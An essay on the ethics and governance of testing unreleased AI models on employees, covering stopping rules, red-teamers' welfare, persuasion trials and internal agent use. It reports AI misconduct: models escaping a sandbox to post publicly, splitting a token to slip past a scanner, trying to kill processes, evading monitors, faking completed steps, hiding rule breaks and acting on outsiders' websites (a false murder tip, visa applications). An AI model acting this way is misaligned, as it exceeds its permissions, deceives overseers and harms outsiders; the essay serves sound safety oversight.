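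Staging also protects less against rarer harms. If the chance of harm is 1% per person, exposing everyone at once harms three people on average, and exposing them in the three groups still harms about 2.2. The protection also depends on who goes first, because five safety researchers who know the model's faults may cope well with something that would harm a new recruit in sales. The first five should be volunteers who understand the risk, but the group of 30 should include people from many jobs.

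### Tests before any employee uses the model

Companies can learn a lot about a model by giving it tasks that people have already done. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that automated checks flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies have little excuse for skipping a test like this, since no employee needs to use the model.

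Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from wide internal use for 24 hours while a team checked it, and has published a fairly detailed account of the process. The team found no sign of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. It also found that the model sometimes invented steps it hadn't completed, and that it was better than its predecessor at doing secret side-tasks without a monitor noticing. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation before giving staff access to the model as an agent.

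The checks missed the worst behaviour that employees later encountered, and Anthropic gave several reasons. Its automated tester struggled to imitate very long working sessions, which were the main concern. Many of the worst actions were so rare that finding them would have taken a huge number of sessions. The team had only a day, so it concentrated on blatant failures. The small group that first had access also used the model for fewer kinds of work than the whole company would.

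A middle stage could help with this last problem. Before giving the model to everyone, a company could let 30 people, chosen for the variety of their work, use it for a week or two. But they would probably miss very rare behaviour. Anthropic estimated that early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and tried to hide it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, and 30 people with 500 interactions each would have only 15,000 in total. Monitoring and the power to stop therefore have to continue after the last group has joined. Anthropic again found rare misbehaviour by monitoring internal use of a later model, Mythos 5.1.

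OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company's tests before internal use had missed some unwanted behaviour that appeared once a limited group of staff had access. In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and then submitted the results to a public GitHub project.

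OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited the model's work. Those participants probably benefited, but if the model had posted a password or a private document, the company couldn't have taken that back either. Staging relies on limiting harm by stopping an exposure, but an agent with internet access can do lasting damage while only five people are using it. The first group should therefore use a version with very few permissions, and the company should widen those permissions in stages too.

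### What counts as an event

A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, for pausing or ending an exposure. Writing it down early matters because people who want a trial to continue can usually find an innocent explanation for a bad sign. Researchers had blamed a viral infection for one of the illnesses in the 1978 study as well. Both explanations were possible and allowed the researchers to carry on.

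The person running a trial should record every event on an agreed list, whatever they think caused it, and let an independent reader judge the cause. For a coding agent, the list might include getting around a block, using a password it wasn't given, changing other people's work or contacting anyone outside the company. For an assistant that talks to staff about their lives, it might include a staff member sleeping badly for several nights, or a colleague worrying about a sudden change in that person's beliefs.

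Near misses should be among the reasons to stop. After OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards, it replayed situations in which the long-running model had misbehaved. The model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. OpenAI classed this incident as low-severity. That fairly describes the damage, but a stopping rule should also account for what would have happened if the command had worked.

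Some events involve a series of steps that each look harmless. When a scanner blocked the same model from using a login token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, so the scanner never processed the whole token. For this reason, OpenAI's new monitor checks the whole course of a task. But when OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. A company shouldn't assume that monitoring every session will catch every event.

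If every event ended a trial for good, companies would often abandon harmless models. Suppose each employee has a 2% chance of sleeping badly for some unrelated reason in the week after starting to use a harmless model. The chance of at least one report among the first 35 people is about 51%. It's better to let nobody new join until the independent reader has looked into the report, and to have the person who is unwell stop using the model straight away. If an agent has got around a security control, the company should cut off everyone's access before investigating.

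### Who can stop it, and who can start it again

At Hopkins, Togias designed the study, assessed the cough and decided to give the next dose. At an AI company, the head of the project could easily have the same powers and also have a launch date to meet. Anthropic's arrangement was better, because a team from several departments made the recommendation. But research leaders, who presumably wanted the model for their own work, decided whether to lift the hold.

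OpenAI's monitor can pause a suspicious session and alert the employee, who then decides whether the model may continue. That's sensible for a false alarm in one session, but it isn't enough for a staff trial, because the employee wants the task finished and can't see whether the same thing is happening to other people. Someone who isn't working on the launch should be on duty throughout, able to see reports from the whole trial and halt it without asking permission. Restarting should require more agreement, including the independent reader's. This will cause some unnecessary pauses, but they are much less disruptive when only 35 people are using the model.

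Companies have shown that they can stop. OpenAI paused internal use of the long-running model after the incidents. In August 2026, it told Axios that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra and was pausing internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, which is close to a stopping rule. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after the hack of Hugging Face, and held back some larger training runs for longer. It restarted one of the largest on 28 August under new safety requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

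In those training pauses, OpenAI worked out the requirements for restarting after it had stopped. This is partly unavoidable, since nobody can specify the repair for an unknown fault, but a company can decide in advance who must approve a restart and what evidence they need. OpenAI gathered good evidence of this kind for the long-running model. It turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and replayed the old situations with the new safeguards before restoring access to a limited group. In the replays, the safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, though OpenAI could only test for problems it had already seen.

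Repairing a model makes it partly a new one. Togias changed the solution after the first volunteer's cough, and the second volunteer's good result made the new mixture look safe. AI companies often make such changes, and Anthropic adjusted its training of Mythos Preview several times while staff were using early versions. If the first five testers use a model for a week without problems and the company then retrains it, they have tested only the earlier version. After a substantial change to the model or its permissions, the company should go back to five people, even if the other 295 are waiting.

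## Testing persuasive and psychologically harmful models on staff

Exposing five people to a model first protects the other 295 only if those five notice harm and report it. A tester who has spent two weeks with an affectionate assistant may not notice that they've stopped phoning their friends, or may not mind.

A psychologically harmful model can affect staff through disturbing content, such as a description of a murder that a red-teamer gets it to write and then has to read. It can also target them directly, by persuading them, flattering them or inviting their affection. Disturbing content generally feels bad at the time, which gives the reader a reason to stop, whereas flattery feels good and may leave an employee wanting more.

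### What red-teamers report

Much of the published evidence on red-teamers' mental health comes from a small study reported in *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024). In the summer of 2023, the researchers surveyed 67 people who moderated online content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. Only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did any red-teaming, and four of those nine also did both other jobs. Participants described guilt, intrusive thoughts and feeling constantly on guard. One had studied white supremacist blogs to learn their language, and then brought it back to the team.

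Zhang and colleagues also found moral injury, which is distress at having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates one's own moral code. The better people were at red-teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves, because success meant making a model produce something vile.

The averages across all 67 respondents were less alarming. Sleep was between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People who spent more hours a week with such content slept worse, but a single survey can't show that the content was why. The survey also left out people who had already quit.

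In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) compared red-teaming with the work of actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators. They collected no new data but borrowed protective habits from each profession. For example, some actors who played seriously ill patients for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms in daily life, so drama teachers use "de-roling", a routine for leaving a character behind. A red-teamer who pretends to be a stalker could do something similar by using a separate account for the role, logging out of it afterwards and talking to colleagues about how the role felt.

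This is sensible advice, but Pendse and colleagues overstate the evidence behind it. Zhang and colleagues wrote that better red-teamers could feel worse, but Pendse and colleagues report that they did. They also say that the earlier study demonstrates traumatic distress among today's red-teamers. That study had seven interviews and nine survey responses, which can show that some red-teamers suffer but not how many.

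In the essay *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, which also has no new data, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out that a company's own red-teamers usually have secure jobs but may not be able to refuse a request to red-team. They also distrust a common sign of safety, that nobody sought therapy. The organisers of a large red-teaming event in 2023 concluded that it had been safe because nobody used the on-call therapists, but people avoid therapists for many reasons, including stigma.

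All three works share an author, Jina Suh of Microsoft Research, and two of them rely on the interviews and survey from the third, by Zhang and colleagues. Their agreement therefore adds little to the original evidence.

### How far the evidence on moderators carries over

Researchers know much more about content moderators, who review users' posts and decide which stay online, but estimates of their distress vary widely. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which 93.1% had moderate to severe distress. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reports 25–33% across two studies, one of which got answers from 80% of the moderators at a company. The lower estimate is probably more accurate, but it is still high compared with students, about 17% of whom score in the same range.

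Clinical interviews give a more careful picture. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 166 content moderators, mostly in countries to which technology companies outsource this work. About 26% scored high enough on a questionnaire to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and almost half scored high enough to suggest depression. The article's 47.8% figure for PTSD covers only the 90 moderators who reported a traumatic event.

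Gauthier and colleagues then compared 19 American moderators with 26 people who labelled data or did technical support. Five of the 19 moderators passed the questionnaire's threshold for PTSD, but trained interviewers found that only one moderator had the disorder. A company that relies on questionnaires could therefore greatly overestimate how many of its red-teamers have PTSD. Still, the interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe than the comparison group's, and the moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, although that estimate is rough with so few people.

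It isn't clear how much the amount of exposure matters. The study with the 80% response rate found more distress among moderators who saw harmful content daily. Gauthier and colleagues found that hours of exposure per day did not predict symptoms after accounting for other features of the job. People who had told fewer others about their work had worse symptoms, perhaps because secrecy isolates people or because people who feel bad talk less. This matters for AI staff, who often can't tell a partner what they did all day. Pendse and colleagues suggest that confidentiality agreements may cover the faults red-teamers find but not how the work makes them feel. A company could state in writing that staff are free to talk about those feelings.

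Moderators often look at real victims, while red-teamers mostly read about invented ones. Knowing that a victim isn't real gives only partial protection. Pendse and colleagues describe a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she answered wrongly. They showed physical signs of stress even when she communicated only by text, although less than when they could see and hear her. Unlike moderators, red-teamers also have to think up the disturbing content themselves.

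The red-teamers in the 2023 survey spent a median of 15 hours a week with content, about as much time as the 166 moderators spent on potentially distressing material, assuming the moderators worked five days a week. The evidence on moderators is therefore a reasonable guide to the risks for full-time red-teamers, but a much weaker one for an engineer who helps out for an afternoon.

### Forty-five minutes of insults

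One experiment does measure the effects of a short exposure. South Koreans often look down on people who attended universities outside Seoul. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of such universities and asked them to spend 45 minutes getting chatbots to express this prejudice. The participants succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts, typically by having the model play a snobbish interviewer or relative.

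Distress and negative feelings rose sharply during the task. Participants also thought less of their group's standing and expected more prejudice from others, though their opinion of themselves as individuals did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted so badly that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the model's insults instead of disputing them.

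The study had no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from doing a difficult task in front of researchers. Participants completed the final questionnaire straight after the red-teaming, and none later reported lasting distress. The effects appeared even though Kim and colleagues had screened applicants for safety and excluded seven whose answers suggested a risk of re-traumatisation.

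Fourteen of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short, and many felt proud to be protecting people like themselves. They may have been right to want more time, but wanting to continue is poor evidence that continuing is harmless, so a company shouldn't extend a session just because the tester is keen.

The experiment also shows why it's hard to decide who should look for prejudice in a model. People who have been the target of an insult can recognise subtle versions that others miss, but finding them is also more distressing for them. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, and found that the work fell disproportionately on marginalised groups. A company with two Muslim engineers shouldn't ask either of them to spend a week getting its model to produce anti-Muslim abuse. It can post a general call for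 volunteers, and pay outside specialists if nobody comes forward.

### Protecting people who elicit disturbing content

In Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 American crowdworkers try to make the company's models behave badly. The instructions warned the workers about what they might see and encouraged them to choose only topics they could tolerate. The researchers also recommended taking breaks and setting a personal limit on exposure.

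A smaller group reviewed the resulting conversations, which Anthropic considered the riskier task because reviewers didn't choose the topics. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it. Anthropic paid them by the hour so nobody had to rush through horrible material to meet a quota. It also gave them a shared chat channel with the researchers.

When Anthropic asked reviewers how the work made them feel, the average score was 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for "ashamed", on a scale from 0 to 4. Some said the tasks were fun. But the survey produced only 49 responses from 15 people, who chose when to answer and did so in a channel run by the people paying them. It also didn't cover the crowdworkers who carried out the attacks. About 50 of them made some 80% of the attacks, so even a good average across all the crowdworkers could have hidden serious strain among those 50.

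Companies have published less about how they protect their own employees. Anthropic's wellness standards are for outside crowdworkers. OpenAI's account of its outside red-teaming, which Pendse and colleagues quote, mentions mental health resources and informed consent. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child sexual abuse online, lists six features of effective red-teaming in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026). They include realism and rigour, but none concerns the testers' well-being, even though few subjects are harder on testers. The guide is mainly about getting and interpreting results, so the omission doesn't prove that companies neglect their testers.

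All 67 people in the survey by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it. Pendse and colleagues report that moderators who talked to coworkers were less distressed, while those who used mental health services were not. This suggests that a company should give red-teamers paid time to talk to one another as well as access to counselling. It doesn't show that counselling fails, because the people who seek it are often the ones in the worst state.

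Some precautions change the work itself. One red-teamer liked using a prepared list of prompts because they hadn't come up with the horrible requests themselves. Automated red-teaming could take over much of the repetitive work, though Pendse and colleagues warn that people may be left with only the strangest and most disturbing cases. The company should then cut their hours as well as their caseload. Contractors need the same care as employees, since some contract moderators had no health insurance to pay for it, and moderators have sued over PTSD.

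### When the tester is the target

Researchers normally protect participants by letting them leave at any time. This works if a person can tell that something is wrong and wants it to stop. A persuasive model can interfere with both. A tester whom the model has convinced of a false claim has no reason to report it as harm. A tester who has grown fond of an assistant may not want the trial to end, and so may hide that they are losing sleep.

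Several pieces of evidence suggest the danger is real, though none shows how large it is. During early testing of GPT-4o in 2024, before its release, OpenAI noticed users addressing the model in language that suggested a bond, although nobody had presented it as a companion. Some may have been joking, and a fond remark doesn't show dependence. A later version of the model became notorious for flattering users.

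People can also absorb the opinions they are supposed to examine. Pendse and colleagues cite reports of content moderators who adopted the fringe views they reviewed, and Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which people made more prejudiced judgements after using a biased AI system. Unlike the material those moderators reviewed, a persuasive model can respond to each of a person's doubts, and it may also have a lot of information about that person.

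Experience doesn't necessarily help staff judge harmful output. A participant in the study by Zhang and colleagues warned that becoming hardened to harmful content can cloud judgement. A safety researcher who has seen hundreds of manipulative replies may recognise the crude ones and stop checking the rest.

The effect on most testers will probably be small. But even a small effect could matter if a tester also helps decide whether to release the model. Anyone with a vote on the release should therefore stay out of the trial or give up their vote.

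### Agreeing to be persuaded

People often agree to persuasion, for example by going to a political rally or asking a friend to talk them out of a bad relationship. They usually know who is speaking and what that person wants, and they can ask someone else afterwards. Testers need similar information, so the company should tell them that the model may try to change their views, whether it may lie, what information it will have about them and who will read the conversations.

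This honesty may skew the results, because a person who knows that the model will argue for a higher sugar tax may resist harder than an ordinary user would. The company can reduce the problem without deceiving anyone about the nature of the trial. It could show volunteers a list of ten topics, let them cross out any they don't want to discuss, and explain that the model will try to persuade them on some of the rest, without saying which.

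One engineer might exclude religion from the topics a model may argue about, and another might exclude having children. The company should exclude some topics for everyone, including medical treatment, a coming election and anything in which it has a stake as an employer. An engineer can validly agree to let a model argue about sugar, but the company shouldn't ask staff to let a model argue that the company pays fairly or has an excellent safety record, because it stands to gain from changing their minds.

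Volunteers should also agree beforehand that an observer may end the trial even if they object at the time, so that either the tester or the observer can stop it. An engineer may insist that they feel wonderful and that the observer is overreacting. The engineer may well be right, since a good assistant can make someone happier. But stopping the trial unnecessarily only means losing a few days with a prototype, whereas if the engineer is wrong, nobody except the observer may be in a position to notice.

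This gives the observer limited power over a competent adult. The engineer chose the arrangement while they could still judge it calmly, and the observer can only stop them from using the model. The observer shouldn't be able to contact the engineer's family or manager without the engineer's permission, except in an emergency described in the consent form.

### Measuring, watching and following up

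Testers can't reliably report changes they haven't noticed, so an outside firm should ask them the same questions before and after the trial. The questions should cover their opinions on the permitted topics, how they sleep, how lonely they feel and how much time they spend with friends. Gillespie and colleagues warn that checks on well-being can turn into workplace surveillance, and that bad results increase a company's legal risk. The firm should therefore hold the answers and tell the company only what it needs to know.

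A comparison group matters as well, because people also change their minds for other reasons. Suppose a company runs the earlier trial, which compared a conversation about a tax with a leaflet, on 40 employees instead of 200. It measures support for the tax on a scale from 0 to 100, and the answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. With *n* people in each group, the smallest difference that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 × 25 × √(2/*n*). For groups of 20, that is 22 points, which would be a very large effect for one conversation.

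Asking everyone for their opinions beforehand makes the trial more sensitive. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, the detectable difference falls to about 13 points. But to detect a shift of five points, the company would still need about 140 people in each group. A staff trial of 40 could easily miss a model that moves everyone's opinion by five points, so the company shouldn't conclude from such a trial, and announce, that the model isn't persuasive.

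One tester can also be in trouble even when the averages look fine, and the observer's job is to find that person. Kim and colleagues had people with training in counselling psychology watch for distress, ready to end the session. With a flattering model, distress may be the wrong sign, because a tester in trouble could be unusually cheerful. The observer should ask testers whether they have gone over their time limit, cancelled plans to talk to the model, hidden conversations, or begun planning a major decision that the model encouraged. The observer should ask this without the model present and compare the answers with those from before the trial.

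The observer shouldn't use the model or earn anything from its release. Reading the tester's long conversations with the model could expose the observer to the same arguments, so it would be safer for the observer to spend most of their time talking to the tester. A friend or partner chosen by the tester might notice more than either the tester or the observer. The tester should be able to refuse to involve a friend or partner without giving a reason, since not everyone wants their partner to report on them to an outside firm.

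The software should enforce time limits so that testers don't have to rely on willpower to stop. Thirty minutes a day for ten days would be a reasonable start for an assistant that people might become attached to. A trial this short won't show the effects of six months of nightly conversation, but nobody should study those effects by giving staff an untested companion for that long. A persuasion trial needs only a few short sessions.

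The company should also plan how the trial ends. Testers who have become attached to an assistant may feel a loss if it suddenly disappears, so everyone should know the last day in advance. Afterwards, the outside firm should explain what the developers trained the model to do, correct any false claims the model made, and ask the questions again. A correction may not undo a change in a tester's opinion, especially if the tester no longer remembers where the opinion came from.

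Testers therefore need later checks. Kim and colleagues gave participants contact details for free counselling for a week, which seems short for a harm that people may be slow to notice. Gauthier and colleagues assessed their American participants again after three months, and *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* describes a study that followed moderators for 18 months. For a two-week trial, checks after a week, a month and three months would be proportionate. They should continue if the tester leaves the company, and they matter especially for someone who resigns during a persuasion trial, because the model may have influenced that decision.

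### Simulated users and paid volunteers

A company can learn a lot about a new model before testing it on people. It can have another language model play a lonely teenager or an anxious investor and see whether the new model flatters them, lies to them or discourages them from seeking other advice. It can run thousands of these conversations overnight, including ones that would be cruel to try on a person. If the new model regularly tells simulated users to stop seeing their friends, the company should fix it without first testing it on volunteers.

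Tests on simulated users can show which tactics a model uses, but they are weak evidence of how those tactics would affect real people. A simulated user doesn't feel lonely or lose sleep, and it may give in to an argument that would annoy a real person or resist one that would persuade them.

Paid outside volunteers are better than staff for measuring how persuasive or psychologically harmful a model is. A company can recruit hundreds of them, with a wider range of ages and circumstances than its staff. Their careers don't depend on the model and nobody in the trial will evaluate their job performance, so they may be freer to say that they disliked the model.

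Outsiders aren't automatically safer test subjects than staff. They know less about how these systems behave, and a lonely person may join a study of an affectionate assistant for the affection. Some will need the money. The company would have to screen applicants, give them the same observers and follow-up as staff, and pay them in full if they leave early, as Kim and colleagues promised to do. It would also have to let outsiders see an unreleased product, but its wish for secrecy is a poor reason to use employees instead.

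### Strangers who never agreed

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people without telling them. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The Decoder reported that their bots wrote 1,783 comments over four months. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* described some of the bots' invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor.

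The researchers had a serious argument for secrecy. People who know they are arguing with a machine may react differently than they would in ordinary life, where someone using a persuasive model probably won't announce it. The forum's users had also, in a sense, asked to be persuaded. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that after revealing the experiment to the forum's moderators, the researchers apologised for breaking its rules but said the topic's importance had made the study crucial.

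But they had asked for it from people, and could reasonably expect that someone who described surviving an assault had survived one. The deception also makes the results harder to interpret. The most successful bots, which tailored comments to the user, succeeded 18% of the time, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of sympathy for invented suffering, so a model that always told the truth might do considerably worse.

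According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*, the researchers even told their own model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent, though none had, and that it need not worry about ethics.

Ethics review didn't prevent any of this. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the university's committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions weren't legally binding. The committee later gave the project's leader a formal warning, although it considered the risks minimal. The researchers decided not to publish, so the users didn't get the knowledge that was supposed to justify deceiving them.

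A company could do something similar to its employees by secretly giving half of them a more flattering assistant. Employees would find this harder to avoid than the forum's users, who could close the page. An employer can also easily ask for their consent first.

### When to choose staff

Staff are the better choice for eliciting disturbing content if they volunteered, have experience of the work and get time to recover from it. A company can look after a permanent employee for years, but it may lose touch with a contractor when the contract ends. Outside specialists are better when the subject requires knowledge that staff don't have, or when a particular employee would have to insult themselves as part of their job.

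Staff are a good choice for the first few short conversations with a persuasive or affectionate model, after simulations have removed the obvious faults. A handful of informed volunteers can spot a new form of flattery that no test was designed to detect, and the company can end the session at once. But staff are a bad choice for measuring how strongly the model affects ordinary people, for conversations about private subjects such as grief or marriage, and for trials that last months.

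Suppose a company has built an assistant to comfort people who live alone. Five employees could each talk to it for half an hour, with an observer present, to check whether it says anything alarming. The company should then pay for an independent study of several hundred outside volunteers, including some who live alone. It should not replace that study by having the five employees use the assistant at home all winter. They would probably agree to do so, but by spring they might be the people least able to tell whether it had harmed them.

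## Using unreleased models and agents in daily work

When an AI company makes an unreleased coding agent its engineers' everyday tool, nobody has to set an end date, as they would for a two-week trial of an affectionate assistant. The agent becomes part of the job, and a newer version may replace it before anyone has worked out what the old one did.

Staff can have a model long before its release. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, and that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. They think the wait before release has generally shortened since GPT-4. But if a company never releases a model, its staff may use it for as long as it exists.

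Over such a period, even very rare faults add up. At the upper end of Anthropic's estimate, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and tried to hide it once in every 100,000 exchanges. At that rate, a company with 1,000 engineers who each have 40 exchanges a day with an agent should expect about two such incidents a week.

An agent also acts on things that other people use. If an engineer gives it access to shared code, work accounts and the internet, it can break a colleague's program or submit a form on a stranger's website. A tester in a persuasion trial can end the conversation by closing their laptop, but doing that won't undo what an agent has already done.

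### Users, colleagues and outsiders

An engineer who asks for early access to a coding agent may lose an afternoon to its mistakes, or lose some of their files. If they understood these risks and could easily have said no, they have consented to them.

An engineer who uses an unreleased agent can also put colleagues who have never used it at risk. The agent can rewrite code that their work depends on or stop experiments they are running, as Mythos Preview did with other people's evaluations. These colleagues probably know that the company uses such agents, but the engineer can't accept the risk for them.

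A company can't ask every colleague about every change an agent makes, and it doesn't need to. People who share a codebase already put up with one another's ordinary mistakes, so the company can reasonably expect them to put up with an agent's bad code too, if a person reviews it before it reaches them. But it shouldn't expect them to accept an agent that can delete their work, because they gain little from that permission and could lose a lot.

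Outsiders, such as the owner of a website or a person the agent describes in a message, usually don't know the agent exists, so they can't object or take precautions. They may never find out why something went wrong.

Staff consent therefore covers only the engineer who chose the agent. An engineer whose manager made it compulsory is in much the same position as the colleague, even if the engineer uses it all day.

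### A false murder tip and 20 visa applications

Several outsiders learned in October 2026 that Anthropic's models had been acting on their systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on other people's servers, submitted sensitive forms, accessed restricted or paid data, and used link-shortening services in unwanted ways. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

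One of the forms was a tip about a murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a site that collects tips about unsolved killings for the Philadelphia police. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the contact details blank.

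The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. If it had reached a detective, it could have wasted hours of work, raised a family's hopes or drawn suspicion towards an innocent person. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it.

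Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 to the public the year before. The danger came from letting it try things out on real websites, so a company shouldn't assume that a familiar model is safe for every kind of internal work.

A State Department spokesman said that another Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports 20 applications for temporary visas, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them when they came to light. The three-month gap between the first application and the rest suggests that nobody at Anthropic had either noticed the first one or, if they had, fixed the cause.

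Park's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, gives more detail about the other cases.

| What a model did | Who bore the harm or risk | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a false tip about a murder | Police, and potentially a victim's family or an innocent suspect | Marked as spam |
| Submitted 20 visa applications | The State Department, and potentially real applicants | None processed when found |
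| Ran calculations on a university's server | The university | Minimal impact, according to Anthropic |
| Took restricted data from a local government's map site | The local government | Minimal impact, according to Anthropic |
| Created links on free link-shortening services | The people who run the services | One of them reported it |

Outsiders bore all of these harms and risks, partly because of how Anthropic chose the cases. Park explains that all four categories consist of actions that involved people or organisations outside the company. The list therefore can't show whether outsiders are harmed more often than colleagues, such as those whose evaluations Mythos Preview stopped.

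Most of the known cases came from evaluations, but that doesn't mean daily work is safer. Anthropic searched its evaluations first, and it runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times, which gave it many chances to catch a problem. It also found models submitting forms and reaching restricted data during internal use, where it first noticed the problem with link-shortening services. It is still searching its records of staff use.

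"Minimal impact" fairly describes the harm that Anthropic found, but the outsiders were lucky that a false tip looked like spam and that the visa applications were still pending. Nobody had asked them to take part, and they could not have known that a company's test was the cause.

More serious cases can also take a long time to discover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that should have been offline. An outside partner had set up the tests wrongly. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some records, so the company didn't find one January incident until August. It has since notified everyone affected.

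After the October report, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could check its security and monitoring. That protects people outside the company from these tests, but not by itself from an agent that an engineer uses for ordinary work.

### Why companies don't wait

Speed, secrecy and containment all give companies reason to start with staff, and speed matters even more when the staff are AI researchers. Apollo Research points out that these researchers are among a company's scarcest and most valuable workers. If a model can do part of their work, the company can build its next model sooner, and that model may do even more of it. Apollo Research worries that this could let the leading company keep extending its lead.

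AI companies have said openly that they want to use their models in their own work. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the company's internal goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. A company that expects gains like these will find it hard to delay using a finished model until a committee has discussed it.

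Some models may also be too dangerous to sell. Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Restricting such a model to internal use keeps it away from criminals but doesn't protect the company's staff from it.

After the security incidents, Anthropic said that it tests models before release because it doesn't yet know what they can do, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. That's a good reason to test a model in a sealed environment, but not to let it use an engineer's accounts, because the company can't yet tell colleagues or outsiders what they might face.

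### Governing models behind closed doors

Many safety policies have focused on testing a model before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that this approach comes from ordinary products, where the main risk is to the buyer. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the example of crash tests, where an unsold car is unlikely to hurt anyone outside the test track. But someone could steal an unreleased AI model, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue a harmful goal during internal work.

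METR compares such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which governments regulate long before anyone sells a product. It recommends testing for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, stronger security and monitoring, and public rules for deciding when to go ahead. It still wants tests before public release but doesn't think they are enough.

METR also objects that secretive companies may put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent. Consent is a very demanding standard, because no factory or airline gets it from everyone it might harm. Societies usually deal with such risks through safety rules, information and compensation. METR wants the public to know what precautions a company takes, and independent experts to check them. These proposals fit the usual approach better than METR's appeal to consent does.

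The 2026 incidents support METR's main point that a model can harm people outside the company before it is launched, or even if it never is. But the incidents were much milder than the disasters METR had in mind, and the false murder tip came from a model that was already public. A police department's risk of receiving such tips depends less on when a model is released than on whether it can submit forms on the department's website.

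Apollo Research concentrates on two grave dangers. A company could unknowingly use a scheming model, one that secretly pursues goals its developers don't share, to help build its successors, or a few people could use powerful internal models to gain control over an economy or a government. Apollo Research found that regulators of dangerous germs, new chemicals and pesticides often limit who may have access and require developers to share safety information before anything reaches the market.

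It recommends similar rules for AI companies. A company would check a model for scheming before internal use and give access only to people who need it. A board would oversee decisions about internal use, and a separate team would monitor the model. Cleared staff and some government agencies would receive safety information before the model went into use, and the company would plan for emergencies with the government.

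Such restrictions would probably help colleagues and outsiders even if the two disasters never happened. An agent that only 50 people can use, for a few approved purposes, has fewer chances to damage someone else's work. But Apollo Research deliberately leaves out many other kinds of harm, so a board that follows its advice could discuss whether a model is scheming and never consider whether it should be able to post on strangers' websites.

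### What a risk report should include

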